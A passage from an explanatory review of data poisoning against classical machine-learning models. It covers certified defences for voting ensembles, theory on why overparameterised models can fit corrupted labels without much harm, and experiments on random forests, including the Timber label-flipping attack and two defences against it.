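Li and colleagues built a tool that accounts for both routes. It takes a training set that may contain up to n inserted points. For each test input, it looks for a set of at most n points whose removal would change the prediction after k is retuned. If such a set exists, those points could have been poison that determined the prediction. The last two columns give the share of test predictions for which the tool found such a set and the share for which it proved that none exists.

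| Dataset | Training points | Possible poison | Can change | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 (2%) | 6.7% | 86.6% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 (1%) | 19.0% | 80.0% |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 (1%) | 26.8% | 71.8% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 (1%) | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 (0.3%) | 23.0% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 (0.3%) | 64.0% | 36.0% |

The tool may use a different set of points for each test input, so these numbers don't measure drops in accuracy. The Letter result means that an attacker who cared about one particular letter could usually change its classification with 1% of the data, not that a single attack could change 94.4% of predictions.

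### Why bootstrapping guarantees little

The same theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary random forest, even though the forest also takes a vote. Under bootstrapping, each tree's sample is made of n random draws, and all of them miss a particular point with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%. In a forest of 500 trees, one poisoned point therefore enters the samples of about 316.

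The theorem assumes the worst case, in which every tree trained on a poisoned point switches its vote to the runner-up. In a forest of 500 trees, that means 316 switches, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Adding trees does not help, because 63% of them would still be trained on the point. In k-nearest-neighbour voting, one poisoned point affects only one voter.

One remedy is to train each voting model on much less data. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the certified version of bagging trained 1,000 models on 20 MNIST images each. A given training image has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of entering a given model's sample, so the expected number of models trained on it is only about a third. On CIFAR10, where 20 images would be too few, they used 300 per model, so each image reaches about six of the 1,000 models on average.

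Another approach is to divide the training data into parts that do not overlap and train one model on each. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Levine and Feizi. It assigns points to parts without using their labels, so a flipped label affects only one model. If the attacker can also change features, a modified point may move to another part and affect two models. Jia and colleagues needed 2,500 parts for MNIST to match the clean accuracy of the other methods in their comparison, which left 24 images per model.

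For models that predict numbers, the method of combining outputs also matters. Suppose five trees predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the mean and median are both 4. If poison changes the 6 to 1,000, the mean rises to 202.8 but the median stays at 4. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this property to turn guarantees for voting into guarantees for regression. To push the median above some limit, an attacker must push more than half of the predictions above it, which is equivalent to winning a majority vote. In the paper's experiments, the method could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

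Hammoudeh and Lowd also argue that the worst-case assumption behind these guarantees is often too pessimistic, because changing one training point rarely alters a model arbitrarily. By accounting for each model's stability, they obtained considerably stronger guarantees in many cases. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary forest. A poisoned point may be used to train 316 of the 500 trees, but if each of those trees confines its effect to a thin strip, few of them will change their vote on a distant input.

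## When overparameterised models fit corrupted labels without much harm

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves that can confine a mislabelled point. Many solutions fit the training set equally well, so if a network fits a wrong label without harming its other predictions, the reason must be the particular solution that gradient descent finds.

Most theory on this question considers an adversary who can change labels but not features. It shows that a network can fit wrong labels with almost no drop in test accuracy when the data have far more dimensions than there are training examples. The drop is usually larger for image networks trained on randomly flipped labels, and researchers still disagree about how much it depends on network width and training time.

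### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

When some labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with some of them. Let R\* be its error, and let Rₙ be the expected test error of a model trained on n examples. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to Rₙ as n grows. With K equally common classes, the outcomes are:

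- Benign: Rₙ approaches R\*.
- Tempered: Rₙ approaches a value above R\* but below 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing.
- Catastrophic: Rₙ approaches 1 − 1/K.

A method overfits benignly if it has the benign outcome and also interpolates its training data. Mallinar and colleagues say such a method fits the true pattern globally and the noise only locally, which is the second premise of the argument for robustness.

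R\*, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, depends on whether the test labels are also flipped. If the classes do not overlap, R\* is 5% when 5% of test labels are flipped at random, and zero when all test labels are correct. Authors use both conventions. Under either one, overfitting is benign if the excess error from a fixed share of flipped training labels disappears as the training set grows. The nearest-neighbour classifier is tempered, since more data does not reduce its excess error.

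Training accuracy cannot distinguish benign from tempered overfitting. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes this point with information theory. Every interpolating model holds the same amount of information about the unpredictable part of its training labels. The two cases differ only in how much of that noise appears in predictions on new inputs.

### A hundred points with one shared feature

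A small linear example shows how a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well. The training set has 100 points from two classes, +1 and −1. Each point has one shared coordinate, equal to its true class, and one private coordinate of size 10 that is zero for every other point.

Let u be the weight on the shared coordinate and vᵢ the weight on the private coordinate of point i. If aᵢ is the point's shared coordinate and yᵢ its label, the model fits the label exactly when

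aᵢu + 10vᵢ = yᵢ

Any value of u allows a perfect fit to the training set, because vᵢ = (yᵢ − aᵢu)/10 makes up the difference. Some of these interpolating models have a negative u and misclassify every new point. The ability to fit the training set therefore doesn't determine accuracy on new data.

Gradient descent on squared loss picks one of these models. If the weights start at zero, every step adds multiples of the training inputs to them. Only one interpolating model can be built up in this way, and it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, or minimum norm. To find it, minimise

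u² + Σ (yᵢ − aᵢu)² / 100

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = Σ aᵢyᵢ / (100 + Σ aᵢ²)

With clean labels, every aᵢyᵢ is 1, so u = 100/200 = 0.50. Flipping five labels turns five of those terms into −1, and u falls to 90/200 = 0.45. The model gives no weight to a new point's private coordinate, which it has never seen, so the point's score is 0.45 times its true class. The model has fitted all five wrong labels and still classifies every new point correctly. An attacker would have to flip 50 labels to bring u down to zero.

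The model fits the wrong labels with its private weights, which are the linear counterpart of the tiny spikes in a forest. Fitting a correctly labelled point takes a private weight of size 0.055, and fitting a flipped one takes 0.145. An input from the same class as a flipped point is misclassified only if its value on that point's private coordinate is more than 31% (0.45/1.45) of the point's own value.

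Ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, gives the same formula for u when it uses only the shared coordinate and a penalty of 100. The private coordinates therefore regularise the shared weight, even though the model fits every label. An ordinary regularised model would not fit the wrong labels.

Real data points share coordinates, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which has much the same effect as giving each point its own. Suppose each point's private component is a random direction of length 10 in d dimensions. A new point then overlaps slightly with all 100 training points, which adds random noise to its score. After the five label flips, this noise has a standard deviation of about 6.3/√d. At d = 10,000 that is about 0.06, far too small to change the sign of a score of 0.45. At d = 1,000 it is about 0.2, and the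 five flips raise the test error from below 0.1% to roughly 1%.

### When the attacker chooses the features too

If the attacker instead leaves the 100 clean points alone and adds one point with shared coordinate 101, label −1 and a private coordinate of size 10 like the others, the numerator becomes 100 − 101 = −1 and the denominator 100 + 100 + 101² = 10,401. The shared weight is then about −0.0001. Because it is negative, the model misclassifies every new point, even though it still fits all 101 training labels.

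If u had stayed at 0.50, the shared coordinate would have given the new point a score of 50.5, and the point's private weight would have had to be −5.15 to bring the score down to −1. Reducing u gives a smaller sum of squares of the weights, so the minimum-norm solution changes the shared weight instead of fitting the point locally.

As with least squares, limiting the feature values blocks this attack. If shared coordinates must lie between −1 and 1, each poisoned point can reduce the numerator by at most 1, so the attacker needs more than 100 points.

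That count assumes the poisoned points keep private coordinates of size 10. If the attacker can set the private coordinate to zero, a single point with shared coordinate 1 and label −1 is enough. The model can fit this point only through the shared weight, so u must equal −1. Every feature of the point lies within the normal range. It is harmful because it looks like a typical member of its class with no individual detail. Similarly, one mislabelled point at the centre of a class forces any interpolating linear classifier to put that centre on the wrong side of its boundary.

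Bounded feature values are therefore not enough for local fitting. Each poisoned point must also differ from the clean ones in a way that lets the model fit it separately.

### Two-layer networks on high-dimensional data

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) prove in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* that gradient descent can also overfit benignly in a neural network with one hidden layer. Their data form two clusters in p dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The adversary changes only the labels, flipping them at a rate that can vary between inputs but averages at most η.

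The hidden layer can have any width. Its activation function is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights on logistic loss, with small steps and a start close to zero. The theorem involves a large constant C, whose value it does not specify, and a failure probability δ. The main conditions are:

- Separation: ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ)
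- Dimension: p ≥ C n‖μ‖² and p ≥ C n² log(n/δ)
- Corruption: η ≤ 1/C

The clusters must also have a roughly bell-shaped spread, and n must be at least C log(1/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, enough training makes the network reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, while its test error is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (Cp))

The test labels here contain the same kind of corruption as the training labels, which accounts for the η. The other term becomes negligible when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p.

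The proof shows that the losses on all training points fall at about the same rate. Logistic loss gives badly fitted points more influence on the weights, so mislabelled points would come to dominate training if they stayed unfitted for longer than the others. In such high dimensions the points are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a step that fits one barely changes the fit of the rest. Each mislabelled point has a direction of its own, like the private coordinates in the example, and the network fits it almost as fast as a clean point.

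The dimension requirement is hard to meet. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million, before multiplying by C. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each, so it falls far short of the requirement. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the dimension to be much larger than the number of examples, and argues that data of fixed dimension are often more realistic.

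The adversary is also weaker than the word suggests, because it sets the flip rate for each kind of input before the training set is drawn. It therefore cannot inspect the actual examples and choose the most damaging ones. The theorem allows a constant share of wrong labels, but C is unspecified, so that share could be 10% or 0.01%.

### Arbitrary errors in the labels

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, study linear regression with no conditions on the label errors. Label i equals a true linear function of the features plus an error ξᵢ, and an adversary can choose the errors after seeing all the features and knowing the true function. The learner returns the interpolating model with the smallest norm, which can be the Euclidean norm of the example above or another one, such as the sum of absolute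 weights.

Their main condition concerns the features, which the adversary does not touch. Roughly, no weighted combination of the features can be close to zero almost all the time. With high probability, the root-mean-square error of the predictions is then at most the larger of two quantities. One is a constant times the average noise level,

√(Σ ξᵢ² / n)

The other part of the bound depends on the complexity of the model class, the size of the true weights and the size of the weights needed to fit the errors alone. For normally distributed features and norms that favour sparse solutions, Chinot and colleagues show that the whole bound is of the order of the noise level. This result requires the true function to be sparse enough and the features to outnumber the examples by at least a logarithmic factor.

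For labels of ±1, flipping 1% of them gives an average noise level of 0.2, and flipping 5% gives 0.45. Changing a single label by 1,000 in a training set of 10,000 gives a noise level of 10, so the guarantee is of little use unless something limits how large the labels can be.

This guarantee limits the harm, but the harm does not vanish as n grows with the noise level fixed. Chinot and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. An adversary can change many labels slightly so that the data look as if a different linear function had produced them, and no learner can then tell the two functions apart. Benign overfitting in regression is therefore impossible against such an adversary, as is exact recovery by any other method.

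Interpolation can do better than regularisation. *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2021) considers linear classifiers when a few directions in feature space carry much more noise than the rest. If the difference between the classes lies mostly outside those directions, the interpolating classifier remains close to optimal, and the paper's error bound gets worse as regularisation increases. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding that stronger regularisation can make a linear model easier to poison. But the extra noise affects training and test inputs alike, so it is not a poisoning attack.

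### A guarantee that limits width

*Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) covers attackers who shift the features of training points as well as attackers who flip labels. The networks have one hidden layer of m ReLU units and are trained with one pass of stochastic gradient descent. The paper assumes that every input is scaled to length 1 and that the features produced by an infinitely wide, randomly initialised network would separate the two classes by a margin γ.

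Suppose the attacker shifts features but leaves the labels correct, and let S be the total length of all the shifts. Each shift must be no longer than about γ/√d, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average test error during training is then at most 1/(γ²√n), provided that the width satisfies

1/γ⁸ ≤ m ≤ n/(γ⁴S²)

With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, a total shift of 5 allows widths from 256 to 6,400. Doubling the total shift to 10 reduces the upper limit to 1,600, and a total shift of 25 leaves no range. The upper limit arises because the proof's bound on how much a shift can change the loss grows with the square root of the width.

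The guarantee also holds if the attacker shifts every point by a very small amount, below roughly 1/√(md). For labels that flip at random, it allows about √n flips among n labels, which is 100 out of 10,000 (1%) but only 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). The permitted flip rate also falls as the network gets wider.

Because the network is trained on each example only once, it may never fit the poisoned points. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the network is robust, but not the explanation that it fits those points locally.

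Wang and colleagues tested convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clean data, accuracy kept improving with width. On poisoned data, it rose, levelled off and eventually fell. They conclude that extremely overparameterised networks are more susceptible to attack, but acknowledge that the theorem does not prove this. It only lacks a guarantee for very wide networks, and no proof yet shows that extra width causes the harm.

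### Networks drawn at random

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask whether generalisation requires gradient descent. They consider a network whose weights are chosen at random from all settings, within some bound, that fit the training set. Such a network can generalise if a much smaller network computes the correct labels.

The argument compares volumes of weight space. A huge number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function as a small one, because once the spare units are switched off, most of the remaining weights can take any value. With enough data, these settings occupy far more volume than the interpolating settings that predict badly, so a randomly drawn interpolating setting will probably generalise.

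With corrupted labels, the small correct network no longer fits the training set. Madhow and Wang add units that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted point and zero at the other training points. The enlarged network fits the corrupted labels and is still small enough for the volume argument to work. This construction is an explicit example of local fitting, but the proof does not show that a randomly drawn network contains such spikes.

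Let the large network have width W and depth D, and the small one width w and depth d. If an adversary changes m of the n labels by a bounded amount, the share of new inputs with a wrong prediction is at most about

W(wD + m)d / n

up to constants and logarithms. Here the adversary sees all the training inputs before choosing which labels to change, so it is stronger than the one in Frei and colleagues' theorem. But the guarantee is much weaker. At a width of 100, corrupting 1% of the labels is enough to make the bound exceed 100%, even with d = 1. The result also concerns a method that nobody could run in practice.

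### What image networks do with flipped labels

Experiments on real images mostly find that corrupted labels do lasting harm. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the classes reduced to animals and vehicles, until it fit every training label. They flipped varying shares of those labels at random and repeated the test with increasingly large training sets. As the training sets grew, the error on clean test images settled at a positive value, which was higher when more labels were flipped. Under benign overfitting, it would have fallen towards zero at every noise level below 50%.

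In their classification experiments, test error seemed to approach a linear relationship with label noise, with each extra percentage point of flipped labels adding about one percentage point of error. Nearest-neighbour classifiers behave roughly the same way. By Suya and colleagues' criterion, random flips reach the threshold for an effective attack but do not clearly exceed it.

A three-layer network trained to fit a small share of wrong labels made mistakes on new points, even with a large training set and almost nothing to learn. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was always the same. By contrast, Wyner and colleagues' boosted trees and forests came very close to always predicting the single correct label in a similar test with 20 features.

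Mallinar and colleagues studied what determines the outcome in kernel regression, which predicts by combining training labels according to how similar each training input is to the new one, as measured by a kernel function. Very wide networks can behave like kernel regression under some training schemes. For data that vary in d dimensions, with label noise of variance σ², interpolating with the Laplace kernel leaves an excess squared error of about σ²/d. Interpolating the same data with the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

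Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, prove that some harm remains for a linear classifier when the ratio r of parameters to examples is fixed. Their data form two bell-shaped clusters, and each label is wrong with probability ρ. Without label noise, the error of the interpolating classifier tends to zero as n grows. With noise, it is at least the smaller of 2.3% and

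(ρ / (c r)) exp(−c r / ρ)

where c is an unspecified constant. The bound does not depend on n, so more data at the same ratio cannot remove it. But it can be extremely small. If c were 1, then ten parameters per example and 10% wrong labels would give a lower bound of about 10⁻⁴⁶ of all predictions. The theorem rules out perfectly benign overfitting without showing that the harm is large enough to notice.

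Wen and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out images rose at first and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the fall was steeper with more noise. Accuracy did not fall this way with the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained for 500 passes on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, also got worse late in training even without added noise, which they attribute to labelling mistakes already in ImageNet.

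### Width and early stopping

Stopping training before the network fits the wrong labels can limit the damage they cause. Mallinar and colleagues found that ResNets stopped at the best point in training came close to the benign outcome on photographs of house-number digits, even with a sizeable share of wrong labels, while networks trained to interpolation on the same data did not. Wen and colleagues similarly prove that the error of their linear classifier can approach zero with early stopping but not with interpolation.

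Early stopping protects the model by leaving the bad points unfitted, so it doesn't depend on local fitting. Wen and colleagues point out that leading models often do not interpolate their training data. For such models, good accuracy after poisoning does not by itself support the local-fitting explanation. Choosing when to stop also requires validation data, and an attacker who poisons that data can influence the choice, as happened with the number of neighbours in k-nearest-neighbour classification.

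Widening a network can reduce the accuracy it loses by training to the end. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, Wen and colleagues made a residual network up to four times as wide. Its best accuracy during training hardly changed, but its final accuracy improved steadily, so the gap between the two narrowed. Wang and colleagues found a decline in very wide networks, but they tested a much larger range of widths, and optimised attacks as well as label flips. Extra width may therefore help up to a point and hurt beyond it.

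The most recent experiments make early stopping look less necessary. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 2,800 CIFAR-10 images of each. They added 1,400 images of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, which made up 20% of the training set. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and their test error stayed close to that level as training continued.

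The automobiles make this an easy case for local fitting, because the test set contains none and the network can fit their labels without affecting its predictions on the test inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs, and again found that the larger networks deteriorated little late in training. The pattern also held across different losses, optimisers and proportions of random labels.

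This is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' results. Their ResNet-18 deteriorated with about 220 weights per training image, while some networks in the newer experiments held up with about 100, so the number of weights per image cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also differ in number of classes, training set size and training procedure, and nobody has yet determined which of these differences matters.

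Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare each network with itself at an earlier stage of training, whereas excess error is defined by comparison with a network trained on clean labels. A network that never gets worse during training may still have excess error, so their finding is compatible with Mallinar and colleagues' conclusion that interpolating image networks are tempered.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also work out exactly when early stopping helps in kernel regression. In their model, the correct label follows a linear rule, and a share ε of the training labels is random. A kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, through which the examples jointly determine the rule, and a remaining part of strength μ⋆, which lets the model fit individual labels. These correspond to the shared and private coordinates in the example of the 100 points. Stopping early lowers the test error only if

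μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half of them are, so heavier noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. Below the threshold, test error keeps falling until the model fits every label. At the threshold, the interpolating model has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. In the case plotted in detail, stopping early helps by only a few tenths of a percentage point. How a deep network might learn features with a similarly favourable balance is an open question.

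## Poisoning experiments on random forests and boosted trees

Random forests lose almost no accuracy from corrupted training features, and fairly little from random flips of a small share of labels. They lose much more when an attacker who knows the training data chooses which labels to flip. Researchers have run fewer poisoning tests on boosted trees.

### Corrupted features and random flips

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) considers an attacker who has almost no knowledge or resources and alters training points at random. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues used four datasets, each with two classes of roughly equal size. Musk2 (1,628 training points) describes molecules that are either musks or not, Android malware (11,607) records which system calls an app makes, Spambase (2,901) counts words in emails, and Retinopathy (864) contains measurements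 from images of the eye.

The attacker altered between 10% and 35% of the training points. Three of the four attacks changed 10% to 35% of the features and left the labels alone. One set the values to zero, another replaced them with values typical of the other class, and the third replaced them with values outside the valid range. The fourth attack flipped labels.

The feature attacks had little effect on the forest's accuracy, which fell on average by 0.2 percentage points when values were zeroed and by 0.5 points in the other two attacks. It never fell by more than 4.8 points.

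We would expect this because a tree only compares each feature value with a threshold, so the order of the values matters, not their size. An extremely large value, which could shift a least-squares line arbitrarily far, has the same effect on a tree as one just above the normal maximum. The altered points also kept their correct labels and most of their features. The zeroing attack was weaker than it sounds, because about 92% of the values in the malware data and 77% of those in Spambase were already zero.

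Flipped labels did much more harm. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a single forest and for groups of 3 and 21 forests that vote, a defence explained below. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Forests | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| | 3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 75.7 |
| | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
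| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| | 3 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 77.5 |
| | 3 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Retinopathy | 1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 |
| | 3 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| | 21 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 58.3 |

In Anisetti and colleagues' figures, the loss grows faster than the share of flipped labels, although they describe the two as proportional. A single forest lost between 1.9 and 3.4 points with 10% of labels flipped, and between 17 and 23 points with 35% flipped. The loss therefore grew roughly five to ten times larger when three and a half times as many labels were flipped.

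Voting probably explains the acceleration. A few scattered wrong labels are outvoted almost everywhere, but as they become more common, they more often form local majorities by chance. In the vote of eleven neighbours described earlier, the chance of a wrong majority is negligible when 10% of labels are flipped but reaches 15% when 35% are. A forest does not vote in exactly this way, but the same effect should apply.

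Even with 35% of labels flipped, the forests lost less than 35 percentage points of accuracy. Random flipping is therefore not an effective attack on these forests by Suya and colleagues' criterion, although a malware detector whose accuracy drops from 99% to 76% would be of little use.

### Voting among forests

Anisetti and colleagues replaced a single forest with several, each trained on a separate part of the data, to protect against flipped labels. Their method joins the feature values of each training point into a string and hashes the string into a number that looks random. The remainder after dividing this number by N assigns the point to one of N groups. The method then distributes each group's points one at a time, in rotation, among N training sets of about equal size. It trains one forest on each set and predicts by majority vote.

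With 21 forests, flipping 35% of the labels reduced performance on the malware data by 0.9 points instead of 22.6. On Spambase, it caused no loss instead of a 17.4-point loss. The defence recovered less on the two smaller datasets, Musk2 and Retinopathy, where performance still fell by 6.8 and 9.3 points.

When 35% of all labels are wrong, about 35% of the labels in each forest's share are wrong too. The defence helps because only one of the 21 forests trained on any particular flipped point, so the other 20 can outvote that forest. The group as a whole usually doesn't fit the bad points, which makes it more like a nearest-neighbour vote with many neighbours than like an ordinary forest. Its robustness is therefore not evidence for local fitting.

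The drawback is that each forest has less data to learn from. With no flipped labels, 21 forests were 1.7 to 4.8 points less accurate than a single forest. With 10% flipped, they were slightly better than a single forest on Musk2 and the malware data but worse on Spambase and Retinopathy. Three forests did better than one on all four datasets with 10% flipped, and were at most 1.5 points less accurate with none flipped. A defender who expects light poisoning should therefore prefer a small group of forests.

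The defence also uses more processor time and memory, though not a prohibitive amount. On the malware data, total processor time rose from about 25 to 45 seconds and peak memory from about 1 to 3.75 gigabytes. Neither grew much as the number of forests increased further. Elapsed training time fell because the forests can train in parallel.

### Ten classes instead of two

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares a forest of 100 trees with two linear classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. They gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. The last three columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

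| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| | Random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| | Random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

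The forest lost less than one point in every test. Losses that small are hard to distinguish from chance with 2,000 test images and a single random seed, which may be why they do not rise steadily with the number of flips. The linear models clearly lost more, but only the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST with 5% flipped had a loss slightly larger than the poisoning fraction.

A forest that loses at most 0.75 points when 20% of labels are wrong looks far more robust than Anisetti and colleagues' forests, which lost 6.0 to 7.6 points at the same level. A likely reason is the number of classes. With ten classes, random flips spread the wrong labels over nine alternatives, so each wrong class gets about 2% of the labels in a region while the right class keeps 80%. If there are only two classes, all the flipped labels go to the same wrong class. Training set size cannot explain the gap, since the malware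 dataset is larger than the MNIST sample.

An attacker could remove much of this advantage by giving every flipped image of a class the same wrong label. Khan and Abusaqer warn that their result concerns simple random flips and does not show that forests resist poisoning in general.

### How Timber chooses which labels to flip

A well-informed attacker would choose the most damaging flips, but they are hard to find for tree-based models. Attacks on neural networks and linear models can follow the gradient of the loss, but a tree has no gradient to follow. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 points out of 1,000.

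A greedy search is simpler. The attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, records the accuracy and flips the label back. After trying every point, the attacker keeps the flip that lowered accuracy the most and starts the next round. With 5,000 training points and a budget of 500 flips, this can require training 2.5 million trees.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, made this search practical by retraining only the part of the tree that a label flip can change. For their attack, Timber, they assume the attacker knows the training data, the training algorithm and its settings, but can change only labels.

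The method relies on how the training algorithm picks a tree's splits. Entropy measures how mixed a group of labels is. With two classes, it is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they are evenly divided. The information gain of a split is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by size. The algorithm picks the split with the largest gain.

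For example, suppose a node deep in the tree holds 11 points, and its best split puts four positives and one negative on the left, and two positives and four negatives on the right. The gain is 0.165. Flipping the label of one positive on the left reduces the gain to 0.05, so another split could easily take its place. Now suppose a node near the root holds 1,100 points in the same proportions. The same flip reduces the gain only to 0.163, so it can change the split only if another one was already almost as good.

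A single flip therefore usually leaves the top of the tree alone and changes, at most, a small sub-tree further down. Timber finds that sub-tree as follows:

1. While training the tree, it calculates how the gain of each possible split would change after a flip. The gain depends only on the number of positives and negatives on each side, so there are just four cases to consider: a positive or a negative, on the left or on the right.
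2. At each node, it marks a training point as stable if flipping that point's label would leave the best split unchanged.
3. To test a flip, it follows the point down from the root to the first node where the point is not stable, and retrains only the tree below that node.

When Timber retrains a tree from a node that holds 400 of 1,000 training points, it uses only those 400. It does the same damage as the full greedy search, in less time on large datasets. A faster variant starts with the label flips that need the least retraining and accepts the first one that lowers accuracy.

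For a random forest, Timber marks the stable points in every tree and scores each flip by the accuracy of the whole forest. Flipping 10% of the labels in Spambase took 6 hours 55 minutes with the full greedy search, 3 hours 7 minutes with Timber and 15 minutes with the faster variant. On Musk2, the greedy search did not finish within ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes and the faster variant 29 minutes. On Breast Cancer, which has only 569 points, Timber was slightly slower than the greedy search.

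The shortcut does not work for boosted trees, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A flipped label can change one tree, then the errors that remain, and then every later tree. The attack therefore takes more computation, but boosted trees are not necessarily safer.

### What chosen flips do to a forest

Calzavara and colleagues let the attacker flip between 1% and 10% of the training labels, always from positive to negative. Besides accuracy, they report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect. The table gives Timber's results with 10% of the labels flipped, with two defences in the last two columns.

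| Dataset | Accuracy (%), clean → poisoned | F1, clean → poisoned | F1 with relabelling | F1 with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 96 → 88 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 99 → 86 | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 94 → 81 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 96 → 71 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Accuracy fell by more than the poisoning fraction on three of the four datasets. On Spambase, it fell about four times as much as Anisetti and colleagues found with the same share of random flips, although the two studies used different forests and class proportions. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of their comparison because the flips had so little effect at these poisoning budgets.

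Timber also did more damage than two attacks that choose which labels to flip without using any information about the model. On Musk2, the stronger of these reduced F1 to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Timber and 0.34 for its faster variant. The faster variant can do more damage because even Timber's full greedy search considers only one flip at a time and may miss better combinations. On the other three datasets, Timber did more damage than its faster variant.

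Because every flip comes from one class, flipping 10% of the training labels can affect a large part of that class. Musk molecules make up 15% of Musk2. If they are the positive class, as the scores imply, the attacker relabelled about two-thirds of them. Wrong labels would then outnumber right ones in many regions, and a forest that fits its data closely would probably predict the wrong class there. Many of these errors would have little effect on accuracy, because a model that never predicted "musk" would still be right 85% of the time.

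But this concentration cannot be the whole explanation. The accuracy and F1 scores on Breast Cancer are consistent only if the larger class was positive, which means the attacker relabelled just 16% of that class. Yet accuracy fell by 25 points, the largest drop of all.

The forests in these experiments were also small, with 7 to 15 trees, and did not use bootstrapping. Every tree therefore trained on every flipped label, and the trees differed only in which features they could use. A forest of several hundred trees trained on different samples of the data should average away more of the damage, but Calzavara and colleagues did not test this.

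### Two defences against Timber

The first defence relabels the training data before the forest is trained. If a large enough share of a point's nearest neighbours have the same label, the point is given that label. The second is a form of bagging that uses a hash function to create up to 40 small training sets, trains a forest on each and combines their predictions by vote. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best F1 on validation data, so the results show each defence at close to its best.

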